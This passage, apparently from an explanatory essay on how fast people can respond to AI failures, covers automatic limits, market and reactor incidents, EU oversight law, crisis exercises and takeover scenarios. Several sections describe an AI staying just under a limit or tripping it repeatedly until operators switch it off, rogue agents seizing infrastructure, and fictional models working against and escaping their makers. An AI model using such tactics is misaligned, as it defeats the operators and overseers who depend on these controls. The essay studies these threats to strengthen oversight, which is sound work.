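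One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only shows results, whereas an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan while it is under way. The distinction is fair, but people can learn some of what they need. Drivers, for example, took over from automation faster once they had practised. But supervisors of a reliable system get very few real failures to practise on.

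Several proposed remedies don't depend on willpower. A reviewer can write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, which prevents anchoring on it. Managers can require approval only for actions with serious consequences, rotate staff, and have someone other than the agent's user approve its work. They can also plant known errors to test reviewers. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that the reviewer catches 60% of real errors of that kind, although with so few planted errors the true rate could easily be 40% or 80%.

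Several agents working together are even harder to supervise. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines, among other failures, cases where oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Staff rotation won't solve that. Better habits can improve a decision, but they usually make it slower.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

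Knight Capital was an American brokerage whose computers handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs started buying and selling shares by mistake. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share trading.

In the preceding days, Knight had installed new software on seven of eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the setting that now turned on the new program turned on the old code there instead. The old code could no longer detect when an order was complete.

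From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error involving the old code. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alarms. After the market opened at 9:30, the faulty program took about 45 minutes to turn 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight eventually lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

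The program had no plan, and its speed was only part of the problem. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. They had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear rule about when to disconnect, so technicians searched for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began running the old code as well.

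Knight's response time included some delay in noticing the problem and a much longer delay in deciding what to do. The firm would have lost much less money if someone had been authorised to disconnect the system first and investigate later.

An automatic control could have stopped the trading even sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but its software didn't enforce the limit. The positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have tripped within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of its other trading.

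### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within half an hour. An automatic limit helped end the fall. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centres on the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. All times are in the afternoon in New York.

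| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-speed trading firms trade 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and the price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) pauses E-Mini trading |
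| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then rises |
| 2:45–3:00 | Many individual shares collapse, some to a cent |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed firms were selling the same contracts to one another, which raised trading volume, so the program sold faster although few new buyers had arrived. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, while those increasing theirs bought only about 50,000.

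CME's safeguard checked whether waiting orders would push the price outside a set range, and stopped trading for five seconds if they would. It could do this without any analysis of what was happening in the market. SEC and CFTC (2010) date the rebound from that pause. Drum (2010) found it unsettling that five seconds had been enough to steady the market, since the events were no longer happening at human speed. The pause seems to have worked, but this was a single case, and the price might have turned anyway.

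The five-second pause gave people almost no time to reconsider, but trading programs could reset and buyers could place new orders before the next sale went through. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee praised the pause but warned that five seconds could be too short if important news broke.

The pause also covered only the E-Mini. Individual shares had no similar protection, and investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. A trial of automatic pauses in single shares across all US markets followed, according to the regulators' account reprinted in Misunderstood Finance (2010).

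### Limits for the seconds, people for the hours

In dangerous plants, automatic limits act first and leave the machine in a state where little can go wrong for a while, so people have minutes or hours to work out what happened. A nuclear reactor does this in several steps:

1. Separate sensors, often four of each kind, measure such things as pressure and power.
2. Each sensor's circuit compares its reading with a set limit.
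3. If two of the four readings pass the limit, the system cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods. Engineers call this a reactor trip.
4. The rods fall into the core in two or three seconds and stop the chain reaction.
5. Radioactive material in the fuel still produces about 6.5% of full power as heat, falling to about 1.5% after an hour. Pumps start automatically to carry it away.
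6. Operators find out what went wrong and keep the reactor cool.

German nuclear plant designers follow a thirty-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to handle the accidents the plant is designed for without operators for the first half hour. The cooling system of the AP1000, an American reactor, should work for 72 hours without operators or outside power. The crew at the waterworks, by comparison, has ten minutes to do everything.

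Requiring two readings out of four reduces both missed dangers and false alarms. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger. The system fails only if at least three miss it, and the chance of that is

4 × 0.01<sup>3</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.000004,

or four in a million. If each sensor also has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of two or more at once is about six in 10,000. Both figures assume that the sensors fail independently.

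The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why designers want to keep operators from acting too early. The automatic systems responded correctly, shutting down the reactor within seconds and starting emergency cooling pumps about two minutes later. Less than three minutes after that, operators cut back the cooling because a misleading water-level reading convinced them there was too much water. In fact, water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it seem closed. Although they had plenty of time, the operators took more than two hours to stop the leak, and about half the core melted.

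US stock markets now have limits for several timescales. Trading in a single share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% limit stopped trading on four days, and trading resumed each time.

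If a valve at the waterworks shut automatically when the water level fell too quickly, most of the water would stay in the tank. The crew's nine-minute response would then be fast enough, even if the manager didn't answer the phone.

### How a limit can fail

Engineers can only set limits on things they thought worth measuring. Knight's software checked that the price on each order was reasonable, but not whether the program was sending far more orders than it had received.

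A limit has to anticipate only the effect of a failure, not its cause. A cap on the size of Knight Capital's position would have worked whether the fault lay in old code, bad data or sabotage. Many different accidents can overheat a reactor, and the same automatic shutdown works for all of them. This argument is strong where harm has to pass through a few measurable quantities, as it does in a reactor or a trading account. It is weaker where an AI can do harm by persuading people or leaking information, because no gauge measures those.

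Cost is a more ordinary problem. If each false stop costs the waterworks $10,000, a tight limit that trips falsely once a month costs $120,000 a year, and a loose one that trips falsely once a year costs $10,000. A manager who loosens the limit sees the saving every year, but may never see the attack that the tight limit would have stopped. A tight limit can also worsen the problem it is meant to contain. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a fall of 5% and ended it for the day after a fall of 7%. Investors apparently hurried to sell before trading stopped. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators withdrew the rule after four trading days.

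Short stops avoid much of this problem. A five-second pause disrupts trading so little that an exchange can trigger it often and save longer stops for problems that continue. Operators of physical plants can't stop as freely, because restarting a reactor or a chemical works can take a day or more.

The most serious objection is that an intelligent opponent, unlike an accident, would adapt to a limit. In 2017, hackers broke into a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram the controllers that shut it down in an emergency. They seem to have made a mistake that caused the controllers to stop the plant, and the investigation exposed the intrusion. The controllers had a physical key switch that could have blocked reprogramming, but staff had left it in the wrong position. A more careful intruder might have disabled the emergency shutdown unnoticed. An attacker who alters the software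 that all four sensors share also invalidates the two-out-of-four calculation, because the sensors no longer fail independently.

An AI could also stay just below a limit. Suppose the valve at the waterworks shuts if the tank drains at more than half the speed of the original attack. The AI drains it slightly more slowly than that, so the valve stays open, but the tank now lasts about 20 minutes instead of ten. The low-level alarm sounds at minute four instead of minute two, and the crew disconnects the system at minute 11, with nine minutes to spare instead of one. The limit has taken away most of the AI's speed advantage without being triggered.

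The AI could also trip the limit on purpose, again and again, until tired operators switched the limit off. The defence is to make the limit hard to remove, for example with hardware that the AI can't reach and a rule that two people must agree to any removal. That keeps the limit working, but the AI could still cause many expensive stops.

### What Article 14 asks of overseers

European law gives people a larger part. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the system's risks and its degree of autonomy. The people in charge must be able to:

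- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

Another part of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority.

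High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, so Article 14 could well cover the AI at the waterworks. These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, give the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists itself, such as water supply, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act doesn't cover military systems, so it wouldn't apply to Patriot.

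Gardhouse and colleagues consider these rules a poor fit for agents, which are meant to work largely without people. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent trained by trial and reward might learn to evade oversight. When they wrote in April 2026, European standards bodies were still drafting the technical standard on human oversight, and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

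Human-factors research supports Article 14's mention of automation bias and its requirement for a safe state. But awareness of a bias is a weak protection against it, and the stop button works only if somebody presses it in time. The article sets no maximum response time and no conditions under which an automatic limit should take over from a person. The requirement that safeguards suit a system's risks might imply an automatic limit for a tank that can drain in ten minutes, but that depends on the standard and on how regulators interpret the requirement.

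## Crisis exercises, response studies and written scenarios

Nobody has faced a crisis caused by a generally superhuman AI, so there are no measurements of how fast one would unfold. Researchers have instead had officials act out such crises, studied what governments could do in them, and written scenarios that follow one from beginning to end. This work is better evidence of how people would respond than of what the AI could do.

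### The robot insurgency

The American research organisation RAND ran the exercise most relevant to the speed argument. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months from spring 2025. In each run, between 11 and 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth run was played entirely by officials.

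Each run lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

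What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China immediately to lock down networks |

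The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. But they found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

### Where the players got stuck

The exercise shows what the players were missing when they tried to decide. It can't show how many hours they would lose to each problem, because the story moved forward a week whatever they did.

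The script withheld the attacker's identity, so the participants' difficulty in attributing the attack was built into the exercise. The exercise showed how much else depended on knowing who was responsible. The scripted week was realistic, however. In the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, nine days passed between the agents' first access and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible.

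Players in all four runs also wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but had no list of them. They fell back on the government's general list of critical sectors, such as energy and water, which doesn't identify individual machines. Private companies own most of these machines, and some of the manufacturers are abroad. Unlike the crew at the waterworks, the players had no switch, and they had many owners to contact instead of one manager. They doubted that the government could organise a targeted shutdown at short notice.

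Coordination was the other obstacle. All four groups wanted help from other countries once they knew an AI was responsible, and said it would be useful to have a channel to China set up beforehand. One group pointed out that it might not be able to trust ordinary telephones and e-mail.

### Exercises since then

Later exercises found similar delays in other kinds of crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without an agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on the developer for information about the model's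 risks, and international negotiations moved too slowly to help.

Another volume of RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven more games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited public anger about AI in the United States before turning to physical attacks. The players again struggled to identify the attacker and choose a response in time. People directed the attacks in both sets of exercises, so these delays don't require a fast AI opponent.

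Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities, according to an October 2026 Axios report relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. OpenAI confirmed that it holds preparedness exercises and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. The exercises are private, so they add little to the public evidence on response times.

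### How long a worldwide response would take

Players in the robot insurgency wanted ways to strike back at the AI, from isolating one data centre to setting off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. Vermeer (2025), who co-wrote the report, later examined the extreme end of this range in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looking for actions that the United States might take quickly, alone and with worldwide effect.

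| Option | Who would have to act or agree | Time to take effect | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the main servers of the internet's address system | 12 operators: nine in the United States and one each in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan | About a day before most address lookups fail | People lose access to most websites and online services |
| Withdraw the main routes between networks | Nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States | Short if they all act together, but Vermeer gives no figure | Nearly the whole internet becomes unreachable |
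| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Nearly every government, and thousands of workers at hundreds of sites | No figure; a complete disconnection would take too long to be useful | Some regions could lose their connections entirely |
| Set off nuclear explosions in space to create electromagnetic pulses | The United States alone, in principle | No figure; there would have to be gaps of unknown length between explosions | Severe damage to power grids and electronics, and a risk of nuclear war |
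| Release software that removes the AI or competes with it for computing power | Not settled, because nobody has built it | Unknown | The software could itself get out of control |

Vermeer doesn't estimate how long it would take to order any of these options, and for most of them it isn't clear who could give the order. The authority is clearest for the most destructive option, because a US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's approval. Vermeer considers this option very unattractive and says that cutting power to a data centre or a region would be better if the target is known.

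If the 12 operators of the address system took two days to agree to shut it down, the response would take three days from the moment leaders recognised the problem, including one day to act. An agreement made in advance could remove most of the time spent deciding, but the shutdown would still take a day. Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, that planning with other countries beforehand would make better ones available, and that prevention matters most.

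### Deciding before the emergency

Several proposals aim to speed up the decision. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents, such as many AI systems competing for resources until they exhaust them, from deliberate attempts by an AI to escape control. For accidents, he recommends automatic limits, which he thinks companies and governments could install now with little political difficulty. For deliberate attempts, he recommends measures that leaders authorise one level at a time. The first level is closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. The next includes cutting off networks and computing power, and the last includes shutting down electricity and production despite catastrophic side effects.

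This scheme requires someone to identify the kind of incident, and the RAND players lacked that sort of information. Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification, and he notes that some incidents could move too fast for humans to decide on a response. One solution would be to start the mildest measures automatically in both cases and require human approval for measures that could do serious harm.

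Gruetzemacher also argues that preparing for the side effects of a shutdown would make leaders more willing to order one. If hospitals have backup power and cities have stored food, fewer people will die if leaders cut the electricity by mistake. These preparations could therefore help leaders decide faster, even though they do nothing to the AI.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. The European exercises a year later suggest that the lack of a clear threshold still delays responses.

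Some systems for coordination already exist. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on China's national emergency system, which dates from the early 2000s. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, recommends protocols that international bodies can activate without waiting for states to agree. It cites the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements as a model.

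How much these plans could help depends partly on how early anyone notices the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* predicts that loss of control will develop gradually, which would give people far longer than ten minutes. But a gradual process can be easy to miss. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that public information alone can't reveal a loss of control in real time. They also rate activity at an inhuman pace, such as days of uninterrupted programming, as a weak warning sign because it is easy to imitate.

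### AI 2027

The best-known written scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with four colleagues at or working with the AI Futures Project. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 by September 2027. Each copy thinks about 50 times faster than a person, so it does roughly a year of human thinking every week.

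By simple multiplication, 300,000 copies at 50 times human speed do the work of 15 million researchers. Yet in the story they speed up progress in AI methods by only about 50 times, because they have to wait for computers to run their experiments. The story therefore allows for much of the objection from physical delay.

In September 2027, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. In October, a memo about the evidence leaks, and a committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is close behind, and the AI's successors kill nearly everyone in mid-2030, after building a large robot economy. In the other, the company restricts Agent-4, investigates it, shuts it down and builds systems that people can understand better.

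Agent-4 thinks equally fast in both endings, so its speed alone doesn't determine what happens. Fast thinking brings on the crisis much sooner and gives Agent-4 about a year of thought for each week of debate, but the committee still has time to choose. In the ending where people lose, they fail to act on evidence they have, and the AI then spends more than two and a half years building the technology it needs.

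The most detailed criticism concerns the date. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), titotal examines the authors' forecast of when AI will be able to do the work of the best programmers. The forecast partly relies on the length of task that AI can complete, and one version assumes that each doubling of this length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the total time for any number of doublings can't exceed

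5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

The model therefore predicts that AI will be able to do tasks of unlimited length within about four years, almost regardless of how capable it is at the start. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and revised the model, but defended the assumption that progress would accelerate. titotal's point about the curve seems right, but it concerns when a crisis might come and has little to do with who would win it.

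### One night in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book (2025) begins when a fictional company, Galvanic, lets its new model, Sable, work on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs. Sable uses some of that time to plan how to avoid its makers' control.

Sable's advantage that night comes largely from running many lines of thought in parallel. Sixteen hours on 200,000 chips adds up to 365 years on one chip. If each chip carried a single line of thought at 15 times the speed of human speech, the slowest rate in the earlier comparison with language models, the total would be nearly 5,500 years in human terms. Each line of thought would still last only ten days on the same scale, so the total is a better measure of how many ideas Sable could explore than of how long a chain of reasoning it could follow.

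The rest of the plot happens over months and years. Sable gets copies of itself out of the company, gathers money and computing power, and works through people who don't know what they are helping. It later causes a pandemic that leaves survivors prone to cancer, and people give it more computers because they need its help to find treatments. The night of thinking matters because nobody follows what Sable is planning. After that, the outcome depends mainly on secrecy, biological technology and people's reliance on the AI, and very little on Sable reacting faster than somebody else.

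In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objects that the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book needs one AI to leap far ahead of its predecessors, and that the book doesn't properly argue for such a leap. With gradual progress, she argues, people would meet weaker misbehaving systems first and could learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that their argument doesn't require a sudden leap, because however gradual the progress, some AI will be the first able to defeat humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on that one.

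The events of 2026 partly support each side. The Hugging Face attack was a warning from a weaker system, and both companies changed their defences because of it. But OpenAI had let the test continue after an earlier warning on 27 June.

### What invented crises can prove

No human player can show what a mind much better than their own would do. In the robot insurgency, the AI's moves were scripted and never responded to the players. Using a real AI helps only to a limited extent. In the June 2026 wargame described in the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI played Russia's side against NATO defence attachés. The attachés and outside experts on Russia judged whether its behaviour was plausible. That is a reasonable test for an imitation of Russia but a poor one for a superhuman planner, because its best move might look implausible to all of them.

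Scenario writers have even more control, since they choose both the AI's moves and the human replies. A detailed scenario can show that a plan needs years of factory building, or that it fails if one committee votes differently, but not how likely that vote is. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so its agreement with exercise results isn't independent support.

Repeating an exercise would reduce the effect of chance, but exercises are rarely repeated many times. Girven, who works on the RAND series, counts 52 runs over nine scenarios, or about six per scenario. A difficulty that would arise in only half of all robot-insurgency meetings still has a 6% chance of appearing in all four that RAND held. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and the groups differed greatly in their experience.

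These weaknesses matter less for measuring human delay, because the AI's moves can stay fixed while real people make the decisions. Exercises may make people look faster than they would be in a real crisis, since everyone is already awake and in the room. But RAND's players had no preparation or plan, and a government that had practised would probably do better.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends more experimental wargames, which compare how people behave under different conditions. Smith and colleagues are considering future runs in which players can identify the attacker quickly. A researcher could give that ability to a random half of the groups, keep the script the same, and time how long each group takes to order its first shutdown.
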